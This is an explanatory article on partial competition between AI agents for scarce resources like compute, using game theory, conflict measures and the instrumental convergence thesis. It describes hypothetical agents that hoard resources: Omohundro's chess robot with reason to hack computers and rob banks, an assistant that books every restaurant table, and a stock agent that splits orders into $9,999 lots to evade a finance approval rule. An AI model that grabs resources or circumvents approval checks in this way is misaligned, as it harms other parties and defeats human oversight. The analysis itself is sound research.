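# Partial competition between AI agents and the accumulation of scarce resources

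## What partial competition between agents is

Two agents partially compete when one's success makes the other's less likely, but their gains and losses do not cancel out. A typical case is two software agents that share a limited supply of computing power. Each has less available when the other uses more, but both may finish their work if they divide the supply sensibly, or fail if they waste it. Two departments that share a budget are in the same position. Most of the vocabulary for describing partial competition comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

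### Agents, payoffs and games

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind that organisations have begun to deploy, in which a large language model is joined to software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to exchange messages, so that it can carry out a task with little supervision. Other agents learn by trial and error from a reward signal (reinforcement learning). An agent usually works for a person or a firm, called its principal.

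A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. Game theorists more often call it "utility", but that word suggests feelings, which the theory does not need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists accept a reading of utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. On this reading, the concept fits a bee or a firm as well as a person. For some purposes the numbers only rank outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 means the same as 300, 2, −50. To add up two agents' payoffs, the sizes of the numbers must also mean something, and both agents need a common scale. If each agent has a task that either succeeds or fails, the chance of success is a convenient payoff, because the sum over all agents is the number of tasks that will succeed on average.

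A situation is a game when at least one agent must anticipate what others will do in order to do its best. For example, someone choosing which of three bridges to cross is in a game if an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and tries to guess the choice. Without the pursuer, they could pick the safest bridge. A strategy is a plan that specifies an agent's action for everything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. It is stable, but it need not be good for anybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess, even though both would be better off if both kept silent.

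### Rival resources and capacity

Agents compete for a resource only if one agent's use of it interferes with another's. A resource is rival when two agents cannot use the same unit of it at the same time. A processor running one agent's job is unavailable to the other, but any number of agents can read a manual in a shared folder at once. Capacity is the amount of a shared resource that agents can use in a given period. Sharing a rival resource causes problems only when the agents' combined needs exceed its capacity. The effect of one agent's use on the other also depends on whether the resource is renewed. Processor time is available again tomorrow and a reservoir gradually refills, but money that one agent has spent is gone for the other.

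### Two agents and ten units of compute

Suppose agents A and B share ten units of computing power (say, ten processor-hours before a deadline), and each has its own task. An agent with x units succeeds with probability x/6, up to six units, at which point success is certain and more units add nothing. Together the agents could use twelve units, but only ten are available.

| Units for A / B | A's chance | B's chance | Expected successes |
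|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 6 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 8 / 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A move from 5/5 to 6/4 raises A's chance of success by one sixth and lowers B's by one sixth. As long as neither agent holds more than six units, A gains exactly what B loses, and the total of their chances stays at 1.67. Each unit A takes beyond six lowers B's chance by another sixth without raising A's. If A takes all four remaining units, B's chance falls from two in three to zero and the total falls to 1.00.

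In economic terms, 10/0 lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better unless another does worse. The 6/4 split leaves A just as well off and B better off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, calls every outcome off that frontier a "conflict" when the agents' goals are partly opposed. By this definition, 10/0 is a conflict even if A and B never exchange a message.

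The split depends on the rules of access. If A draws first and B takes what it can use of the rest, A does equally well with any whole number of units from six to ten, and B cannot change how many A takes. All five outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, including the wasteful 10/0 and the harmless 6/4. Games that are not zero-sum mostly have more than one equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the concept alone does not determine which one occurs. The payoffs here give A no reason either to stop at six or to take more. A's choice must depend on something the example leaves out, such as a price per unit or doubt about whether six will be enough.

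The competition also depends on how much compute is available and how much each task can use. With twelve units in stock, there would be no competition, since both agents could have six. If instead each task could use all ten units, with a success probability of x/10, the two probabilities would add up to 1.00 for every division of all ten units, and the agents' interests in dividing the compute would be completely opposed.

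### Why "makes less likely" is a causal claim

Suppose A and B run on the same server, which breaks down one night in ten, and both tasks fail on those nights. The two agents' results will be positively correlated, even though neither agent has done anything to the other. Results can also be negatively correlated without competition. For example, an agent that sells umbrellas and an agent that sells ice cream will have their good days at different times because of the weather.

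We can test whether two agents compete by changing the amount one takes, holding everything else fixed except what follows from that change, and checking whether the other's chance of success changes. In the ten-unit example, giving A a sixth unit lowers B's chance from 0.83 to 0.67. Records alone can hide this effect, because a shared breakdown makes even real competitors succeed and fail together.

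Once the 5/5 split is in place, whether A succeeds at its task does not affect B's task. What harms B is A taking units in order to succeed. "Reaching its goal" therefore has to include the steps an agent takes to get there, and when a resource is scarce, those steps cause most or all of the harm.

### Zero-sum conflict, common interest and coordination failure

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) sorted games by how far the players agree about which outcomes are better. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who travel on separate trains, have no contact, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. In one version, Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. That game is zero-sum, or constant-sum, which means that the payoffs add up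 to the same total in every outcome, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Chess is the standard example. In another version, both men win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is, so their interests coincide. Schelling was most interested in a version where both win only if they meet, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. He called such games "mixed-motive" and remarked that the language has "partners" and "opponents" but no very good word for people who are both.

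Schelling tells the types apart with a diagram in which each outcome is a point and the two payoffs are its coordinates. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure common interest they lie on a rising one. A mixed game has at least one pair of points joined by a falling line and at least one pair joined by a rising line. By this test the ten-unit example is mixed only if we count outcomes in which some compute goes unused. As long as A and B divide all ten units, no change of split helps both of them or hurts both of them. But if each holds four units while two stand idle, both have a chance of 0.67, and both would prefer 5/5. Outcomes with idle units count because Schelling held that an analyst must allow for every outcome that could matter, including threatened damage and promised compensation. On that view, a rivalry over something that the rivals can also break,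 trade or leave idle is seldom pure conflict. Two agents' interests can therefore conflict to different degrees, and there are several ways to measure how strongly they do.

When there are more than two agents, the relation between any two of them can differ from the relation among them all. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four players, either language models or people, fight over a map of twelve territories. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. At most one player can win, but two players can still raise each other's chances at the expense of the rest, most easily when they are after different regions. Language-model agents won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when they could not.

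In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents have a common interest only if their preferences over outcomes are identical and not merely symmetric. Having the same sort of goal is therefore not enough. Two agents that write and test one program for one user have a common interest if each counts the finished program as its success and cares about nothing else. If two agents each want a prize that only one can win, their preferences are symmetric but not identical. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial market where every agent has the same objective, to maximise its own profit. Each agent can still pursue that objective against the others.

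Agents that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it, and this is not competition either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a small experiment with GPT-3.5, now an old model. The researchers trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Nobody gained from the blocked road. If the agents can communicate, they can easily avoid such failures by having one announce its move and the other follow, and neither has a reason to lie. But if A could get more compute by claiming to need all ten units, it might have a reason to lie at B's expense.

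### Competition without hostility

Agents can partially compete without ill will or any other attitude towards each other. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retail company. One agent manages stock and aims never to run out. Another manages cash and aims to tie up as little money as possible in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, and the cash agent starts to delay the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and surplus stock, while both agents meet their own targets. Neither agent's target refers to the other agent. The case is hypothetical, but it makes no unusual assumptions about the agents, which have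 sensible-looking targets and draw on the same money.

An agent may not know that it has competitors. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson (2026) had seven small language models choose, round after round, whether to try for a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. The models did not know the limit or how many others there were. Competing agents can also have unrelated tasks, since very different goals often call for the same means (the instrumental convergence thesis).

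### Where AI agents share limited supplies

There are many plausible cases of deployed agents competing in this way, but less evidence that they already do. Johnson writes that populations of autonomous AI devices are doing so now, but his experiment used models of 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, in a controlled setting. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described advanced multi-agent systems as rare or confined to places such as automated warehouses. Deployment has grown since, and the scarce resources agents would compete for are commonplace.

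Compute is the most obvious resource that agents compete for. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that compete for cheap hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and that can pay a fee to change the order of the job queue. It also studies competition for customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a shared allowance of calls to an online service, which no single agent has an incentive to conserve. Its two physical examples are water in a reservoir and capacity on a power line. Agents can also compete for the limited bandwidth of communication networks.

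Other scarce resources are bookings. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents of well-resourced users could capture most appointment slots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Until the user cancels the extra reservations, those tables are like A's seventh to tenth units of compute, because their holder has no use for them and nobody else can get them.

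## How far two agents' interests conflict

How strongly two agents conflict over a limited supply depends on how much each additional unit is worth to them, as well as on the number of units. In the ten-unit example, changing how much the units are worth to A and B can give them more shared interests or none.

### How value depends on quantity

The table gives the sum of the two agents' payoffs under four rules.

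| What x units are worth to an agent | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/6, up to six units (the original rule) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 with at least six units, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The square root of x/10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| The agent's share of all units held | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some tasks are worth nothing until they have everything they need. For example, a program that needs six units of memory does not run on five. If A and B each need six of the ten units, only one of their tasks can succeed, and the split that looks fairest, 5/5, wastes all ten. Both would do better by tossing a coin for six units, which gives each an even chance of success instead of none.

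With square-root returns, an agent's first units are worth the most to it. If A holds all ten units and gives one to B, A loses 0.05 and B gains 0.32. The total is highest at a 5/5 split (1.414, against 1.407 at 6/4) and falls with each step away from it, but A still prefers six units to five.

Two agents' interests are completely opposed when each agent's payoff is its share of the units the two hold. The payoffs then add up to 1.00 even if some units go unused. If each agent holds four units and two are unused, both get 0.50, just as they do when each holds five, so they have no joint reason to avoid waste. Agent A even gains when agent B loses units that A does not get, because five out of seven is a larger share than five out of ten.

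Agents' interests also conflict over goods they value for rank, such as speed in trading. If two trading agents race to fill the same order, only the faster one gets it, and doubling both agents' speed doesn't change which one wins. The prize is zero-sum, but if speed costs money, the situation as a whole is not, because both agents could save money by forgoing the extra speed.

A larger supply therefore helps only under some of these rules. Twelve units end the conflict whether a task's value builds up gradually or arrives all at once with the sixth unit. With square-root returns and no ceiling, more supply makes both agents better off, but each would still like some of the other's units. When only share or rank counts, no supply is large enough to end the conflict.

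### Supplies that renew and supplies that do not

Suppose agents A and B each have a task that needs six processor-hours, ten processor-hours become available every night, and neither task is urgent. A can run its task tonight and B can run its task tomorrow, so both succeed. The agents conflict only over who waits, which matters more the closer the deadlines are. If the ten processor-hours are instead prepaid credits that nobody will top up, waiting does not help, because there will only ever be enough for one task.

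An unused processor-hour is lost, so if A leaves one free tonight, B benefits only if it has work to run tonight. A credit that A doesn't spend stays available to B for as long as the stock lasts, so wasting one can harm B a month later.

Other stocks, such as fish, grow back from whatever remains. If the remainder doubles overnight up to a limit of ten units, two agents that together take five units a night can continue indefinitely, but if they take all ten on the first night, they get nothing afterwards. The agents therefore have a shared interest in the size of the stock, even though they compete over how to divide each night's catch.

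### The restrain-or-grab game

A small game in which the agents can also reduce the total is useful for comparing measures of conflict. Suppose A and B return to the original rule and choose at the same time between restraint, which means asking for five units, and grabbing, which means asking for six. If both show restraint, each has a 0.83 chance of success. If only one grabs, its chance is 1.00 and the other's is 0.67. If both grab, their jobs collide and the restarts use up four of the ten units, leaving each agent with three units of useful work and a chance of 0.50.

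Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one grabs and the other restrains itself. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If B grabs with probability q, A's chance is 0.83 − 0.17q if it restrains itself and 1 − 0.5q if it grabs. These are equal when q is one half, so in this equilibrium each agent grabs half the time, they collide in a quarter of the rounds, and each has an average chance of 0.75. They would both do better if they always restrained themselves, but either could then gain by grabbing.

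### The change in an agent's chance of success

The definition of partial competition suggests measuring conflict as B's chance of success when A succeeds minus B's chance of success when A fails. Whether a negative number indicates competition depends on how the agents came to share the supply.

Suppose A and B alternate nights drawing first, with the first taking six units and the other getting four. Over many nights, B succeeds 80% of the time when A succeeds and always when A fails, a difference of −0.20. If they instead split the units 5/5 every night, each succeeds or fails independently of the other and the difference is zero, even though each would gain just as much from taking a unit from the other. If they alternate but the server breaks down one night in ten, causing both to fail, B still succeeds 80% of the time when A succeeds but only 60% of the time when A fails. The difference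 is then +0.20, although the agents compete exactly as before.

Intervening on A's allocation, as in the causal test, avoids this problem, but the result depends on the comparison chosen. B loses only 0.17 when A gets a sixth unit, but goes from certain success to certain failure when A gets ten units instead of none. In the restrain-or-grab game, when A grabs, B loses 0.17 if it restrains itself and 0.50 if it grabs too.

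Even a well-chosen comparison measures only B's loss. B loses the same amount when A takes a sixth unit, which A can use, as when A takes a seventh, which A can't use. A measure has to include both agents' payoffs to distinguish a transfer from pure waste.

### Correlation of payoffs

A 2021 question on the forum LessWrong, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, asked for a number that would place any two-player game on a scale from constant-sum games to games in which both players always receive the same payoff. One reply proposed the correlation between the players' payoffs across the outcomes. This correlation is −1 in a zero-sum game, +1 when the payoffs rise and fall together, and 0 when they are unrelated.

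In the restrain-or-grab game, the correlation between the two agents' payoffs is +0.20 when the four outcomes are weighted equally. It is positive because the collision, where both agents grab, is bad for both, and its effect on the correlation outweighs that of the other three outcomes. Without the collision, the remaining payoffs lie on a downward-sloping line, so the correlation is −1.

Outcomes that will never happen can also change the correlation. Suppose each agent could also crash the server, leaving both with nothing. Neither agent would ever gain by doing so, but the five extra outcomes raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.92. Weighting each outcome by how often the agents reach it would remove the crashes from the calculation. But if A always grabs and B always restrains itself, only one outcome occurs, and the correlation is undefined.

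A correlation of −1 between two players' payoffs does not guarantee a fixed total. In a game from Kalai and Kalai (2013), *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, one player can either do nothing, which leaves both players with $0, or make a sacrifice that costs it $1 and brings the other $3. When there are only two outcomes and the players' payoffs move in opposite directions, the correlation is always −1. Yet the sacrifice creates $2 of value, and if the other player hands over $2 in return, each ends up with $1. Correlation does not reflect this gain because it does not depend on the scale of either player's payoffs.

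### The common part and the opposed part

Kalai and Kalai split a two-player game into a common part and an opposed part, each with the same moves as the original game. If an outcome gives the first player A and the second player B, both receive (A+B)/2 in the common part. In the opposed part, the first player receives (A−B)/2 and the second receives (B−A)/2. Adding the two parts restores the original payoffs. In Schelling's diagram, the common part measures position along the rising diagonal, and the opposed part along the falling one.

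| A's move / B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff | Common part | Opposed part, for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain / restrain | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Grab / restrain | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| Restrain / grab | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Grab / grab | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The common part of the payoffs is 0.83 unless both agents grab, which lowers it by 0.33. The opposed part is never larger than 0.17, and it favours grabbing by that amount whatever the other agent does. If one agent restrains itself, the other can therefore gain 0.17 by grabbing without lowering the common part. This makes mutual restraint unstable, even though the conflict is small compared with what the agents can lose together.

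When the two agents' payoffs have equal variance, their correlation is the variance of the common part minus that of the opposed part, divided by the sum of the two. The correlation of 0.20 therefore means that the common part accounts for 60% of the variation and the opposed part for 40%. All the variation in the common part comes from one outcome, which cannot be seen from the correlation alone.

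Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should receive if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. Each player gets an equal share of the best total they can earn together, adjusted by what it could secure in the opposed part. They illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. One vendor makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2, and they share sales equally if they choose the same location. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. Under the best joint plan, the $1 vendor goes to the airport and earns $40, while the $2 vendor has the beach to itself and earns $200. An equal division of the $240 would give each vendor $120, but the adjustment for the opposed part shifts $25 to the $2 vendor, which is in the stronger position. The $2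 vendor therefore pays the other $55, and they end up with $145 and $95. Each is $45 better off than when both were at the beach.

In an earlier short paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai describe the limits of this solution. The solution requires binding agreements with side payments and assumes that players care only about the average amount they receive, not about risk. The split extends to more than two players, but the solution also needs the value of the opposed part, which is defined only for two. Compute can replace money as long as neither agent has more than six units, because each unit transferred then moves one sixth of a success from one agent to the other. If a task fails with fewer than six units, small payments in compute achieve nothing.

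The split also depends on a common scale for the payoffs. If B's task is worth three times as much as A's, the common part is no longer the same at 5/5 and 4/6 but rises from 1.67 to 1.83, although neither agent's preferences have changed. An operator who owns both agents may want this weighting, because it reflects what the tasks are worth to the operator. If the agents have different owners, somebody first has to justify the exchange rate between their payoffs.

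### Harm in one direction and haggling over a price

When A always draws first and B takes what is left, A can harm B but not the reverse. A's payoff is the same whether it draws six units or ten, so the correlation is undefined. The split does change with the harm. When A draws ten units instead of six, the common part falls from 0.83 to 0.50 and the opposed part rises from 0.17 to 0.50. But the numbers would be the same if A drew six and B threw its own four units away, because both measures are calculated from the payoffs alone, regardless of whose choice produced them.

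In another reply to the LessWrong question, Vanessa Kosoy scores each player's behaviour towards the other separately. The score compares the effect of a player's choice on the other player with the best and worst effects it could have had. The agent that draws first scores 1 if it takes four units or fewer, 0.67 if it takes six, 0.33 if it takes eight and 0 if it takes ten. B has no score towards A, because nothing B does affects A. However, the score measures a player's choice rather than how far the players' interests conflict, so a player that deliberately loses a zero-sum game gets a perfect score.

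Trading partners present a different difficulty, because the correlation between their gains depends on how many prices are listed as possible outcomes, even when the trade is the same. Suppose an agent has spare compute that is worth 2 to it and 8 to a buyer. At any price between 2 and 8 both gain, and their gains always add up to 6, so the correlation across prices is −1. But they also share an interest in completing the deal, since neither gains if it fails. Including the failed deal as an outcome gives a correlation of −0.08 if the listed prices are 3, 5 and 7, and −0.56 if they are every whole number from 2 to 8.

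The split into common and opposed parts handles this case better. The common part is 3 if they trade and 0 if they do not, and the opposed part, from the seller's point of view, is the price minus 5. The buyer and seller compete over the price but share an interest in trading. If the seller's goal is to sell at 7 or more and the buyer's is to pay 3 or less, the seller's success makes the buyer's less likely. Whether the two are in partial competition therefore depends on whether their goals are to trade at all or to trade at a good price.

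### Agents with principals, and larger groups

When agents act on behalf of people, conflict between the agents is only one possible source of trouble. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates failures of control, where an agent does not serve its principal, from failures of cooperation, where the agents do not work well together. Either can arise from differing preferences or from limited ability. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it is alone on the motorway and 2 if it is alone on the beach road. If both take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads, and 6 if each could have the motorway to itself,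 which is impossible.

The gap between 6 and 4 measures how incompatible the cars' best outcomes are, and the same calculation works for the compute example. Two agents with six units each would both get 1.00, but ten units allow an average of at most 0.83, so the gap is 0.17. The gap is zero with twelve units and 0.29 with square-root returns. It is 0.50 both when tasks fail below six units and when agents care only about their share, even though bad choices can waste everything in the first case and nothing in the second.

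Sourbut and colleagues measure how similar agents' preferences are by first putting the payoffs on a standard scale, which in their experiments sets the average payoff to zero and the overall size to one. They then measure how far each agent's payoffs are from those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total, giving more weight to agents with more at stake. On this scale, the score for two agents with equal stakes is 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the payoff correlation. It is 0 for a zero-sum game, 1 for identical preferences and 0.37 for the restrain-or-grab game. Because this two-agent score depends only on r, it shares the faults of correlation, including the sensitivity to outcomes that nobody would choose. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately count all outcomes because, they argue, what happens in a game does not change how far the players' preferences agree.

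Similar preferences are provably not enough for a good result. In some games with a single equilibrium, the similarity score can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the agents lose almost everything they could have had. The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how this can happen. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Their payoffs therefore never differ by more than 4. Yet whenever both name the same number above 2, either agent would gain by naming one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

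For this reason Sourbut and colleagues measure the agents' ability to cooperate separately from the similarity of their preferences, as the part of the loss they avoid. In the restrain-or-grab game, the worst equilibrium gives each agent 0.75 and the best average is 0.83, so agents that average 0.79 have recovered half of the difference. Ability to cooperate is harder to estimate from observation than similarity of preferences, because payoffs in a sample of outcomes are enough to compare preferences, but judging ability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

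For larger groups, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. It computes this probability separately for each area of concern, so the same two agents can agree in one area and conflict in another. If a group is evenly divided among k mutually exclusive goals, the probability approaches (k−1)/k as the group grows, which is one half for two goals and three quarters for four.

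The method suits disagreements about what should happen better than competition for supplies. Under its definition, two agents with the same goal have no conflict, so two agents that each want as much compute as possible would count as aligned unless the goal specifies who gets it. Comparing agents in pairs can also miss a shortage. If three agents need four units each and there are ten units, any two can succeed together, but not all three.

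### Using a resource up and blocking access to it

An agent can deprive another of a resource by taking it or, without using any of it, by hindering the other's access. Payoffs alone do not show which has happened. Ecologists call these exploitation competition and interference competition. In *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, DeLong and Vasseur (2011) define exploitation competition as others consuming or controlling a resource, which leaves less of it. In interference competition, the resource is still there, but interactions with others reduce access to it. These interactions need not be aggressive, and can include animals simply getting in each other's way.

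Both kinds of competition occur in the restrain-or-grab game. When A takes six units and B gets four, A has used up something B wanted. When both grab, restarts use up four of the ten units, and neither agent gets any work out of them. Similarly, an agent that floods a job queue with requests can keep others from using idle processors. The over-eager assistant's restaurant bookings are closer to the border between the two kinds. The tables stay empty, but under DeLong and Vasseur's definition this is exploitation because the assistant controls them.

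Researchers can measure interference by holding the amount of food constant and varying the number of animals. In the model that DeLong and Vasseur use, the rate at which each animal finds food is proportional to the number of animals raised to a power m. If m is 0, the animals do not interfere with each other. If m is −1, doubling their number halves each one's rate, so the group finds no more than before. Across 35 estimates made with methods they considered unbiased, the median was −0.7. At that value, doubling the number cuts each animal's rate by 38% and raises the group's total by only 23%. Three estimates, including one for wolves hunting moose on Isle Royale in Lake Superior, were about −2, at which doubling the number halves the group's total. These figures come from animals, mostly in laboratories, and do not measure the effect among software agents, but one could run the same test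 on agents by adding more of them to a fixed supply.

Another way to separate the two effects is to allow one without the other. *Factor in Fear* describes a laboratory experiment that did this with spadefoot toad tadpoles, some of which develop into carnivores. Tadpoles of an intermediate type grew significantly worse than their carnivorous competitors when both exploitation and direct interference were possible. The other combinations of competitor and treatment did not differ. An experimenter who had only observed tadpoles sharing both food and space could have attributed the whole difference to competition for food.

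The kind of competition depends partly on whether the resource can be divided. *Resource competition and technological diversity*, which applies ecological ideas to firms, associates indivisible resources with direct fights, while competitors for a divisible resource may share it by using it at different times or places. Ten units of compute are divisible in principle, but if each of two agents' tasks needs at least six, the agents are competing for a single usable block. Crowding may also matter. DeLong and Vasseur left open whether interference is a fixed trait of a population or increases with density, and *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* reports, as its title indicates, a case in which it increases.

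The same paper cites plant studies in which more plentiful resources had opposite effects on competition. In one perennial grass, competition above ground weakened as more light became available. In an annual herb, competition was most intense when light and nitrogen were both plentiful.

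## Why agents with unrelated goals want the same resources

An agent that translates novels and an agent that forecasts river levels have unrelated goals, but if they run on the same processors, each can lower the other's chance of success. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that we should expect such conflicts among capable agents, almost regardless of their goals.

They distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a terminal goal. For the first agent, the translation is a terminal goal and getting processor time is an instrumental one.

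### The argument in four premises

Steve Omohundro (2008) started from the idea that an advanced AI system will look ahead and choose the actions it believes are most likely to meet its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a lecture on the same paper, his example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, and that an agent has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds computing power and money to the list. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

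Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some instrumental goals would increase an agent's chances of success for a wide range of terminal goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, we wouldn't say people have a drive to file tax returns, which they do because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

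Omohundro and Bostrom wrote mainly about what a single powerful system would do. Getting from there to competition between agents takes four premises:

1. More resources help with most terminal goals.
2. Capable agents will therefore pursue them.
3. The supply is limited where it matters.
4. Taking resources is cheaper for an agent than trading for them or going without.

If all four hold, agents with unrelated goals will reduce one another's chances.

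### Taking from regions the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each one. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up resources or yield new ones. The agent's payoff is the sum of one term per region, each depending on that region's final state, and the agent follows whatever plan gives the highest payoff. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same in every state.

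Regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, so whatever the agent does in a region it is indifferent to, it does for the sake of the other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources without any permanent loss, although it may need some resources to get started. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace.

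Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. This result is weak because other optimal plans may leave the region alone, just as agent A in the ten-unit example does equally well with six units or ten. But if the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan takes them. According to a further theorem, an agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose from any change in the region's condition.

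Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its payoff is the number of ones, with some regions weighted more than others.

Suppose the agent's home region starts as 0000 and a neighbouring region as 1010. Using only its home region, the agent can get at most two ones, by burning two bits and flipping the other two. If it instead burns all four bits in the neighbouring region, it can flip all four at home. An agent that is indifferent to the neighbouring region therefore burns everything there, as does one that values a one there less than half as much as a one at home. If the agent values a one there between half as much and just as much as a one at home, it keeps the two ones there and burns the two zeros.

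Suppose a second agent wants the neighbouring region to stay at 1010. The second agent loses in all of these cases, including the one where the first agent values part of what is there. The first agent has no goal involving the second and gains nothing from its failure.

However, the model has only one decision-maker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that it can represent other agents only if we assume that the first agent can predict the results of its actions in regions where others are present. The second agent in the example does not resist, retaliate or offer a deal. The first agent also finds the best possible plan, which no real agent can do, so the theorems describe what an agent has reason to do if it can work out how.

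### Goals that can be fully satisfied

Premise 1 is limited to "most" goals because there are exceptions. For example, an agent whose task is to keep the electricity bill down has a reason to leave processors idle. A more common exception is a goal that an agent can fully achieve with a limited amount of resources. In the ten-unit example, each task needs six units, and a seventh would not help.

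Bostrom argued that even a goal with a fixed target might not limit what an agent acquires. His example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

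This reply depends on Bostrom's condition that acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting a mistake that remains. The first check raises the agent's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the downside of each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 percentage points, it will stop after two. Even a very small downside is therefore enough to stop the agent from accumulating more resources.

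One proposal for limiting how much an agent takes is to have it accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon in 1956, but they doubt it would make a powerful agent safe, because a drastic plan can also be good enough. The same problem arises with a small supply, since drawing all ten units is as acceptable for agent A as drawing six. Agents may also have reasons to take more than their tasks need, such as doubt about future supply.

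Agents can still compete even if each takes only what it needs, as A and B do. The argument therefore does not require agents that want unlimited resources, since a large number of agents with modest needs is enough.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from premise 1 to premise 2. He splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve any of a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals and may not be willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values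 other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The objection works well against Omohundro's examples of break-ins and bank robberies, but less well against the ordinary ways agents use up a shared supply. An agent that adds a job to a queue breaks no rule, and it may not know that anyone else is waiting. Thorstad contrasts robbing a bank with hoping to receive his monthly salary, and he accepts that most people sometimes pursue money in such ordinary ways. His main target is the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, whereas agents can compete over a limited supply just by pursuing resources in ordinary ways.

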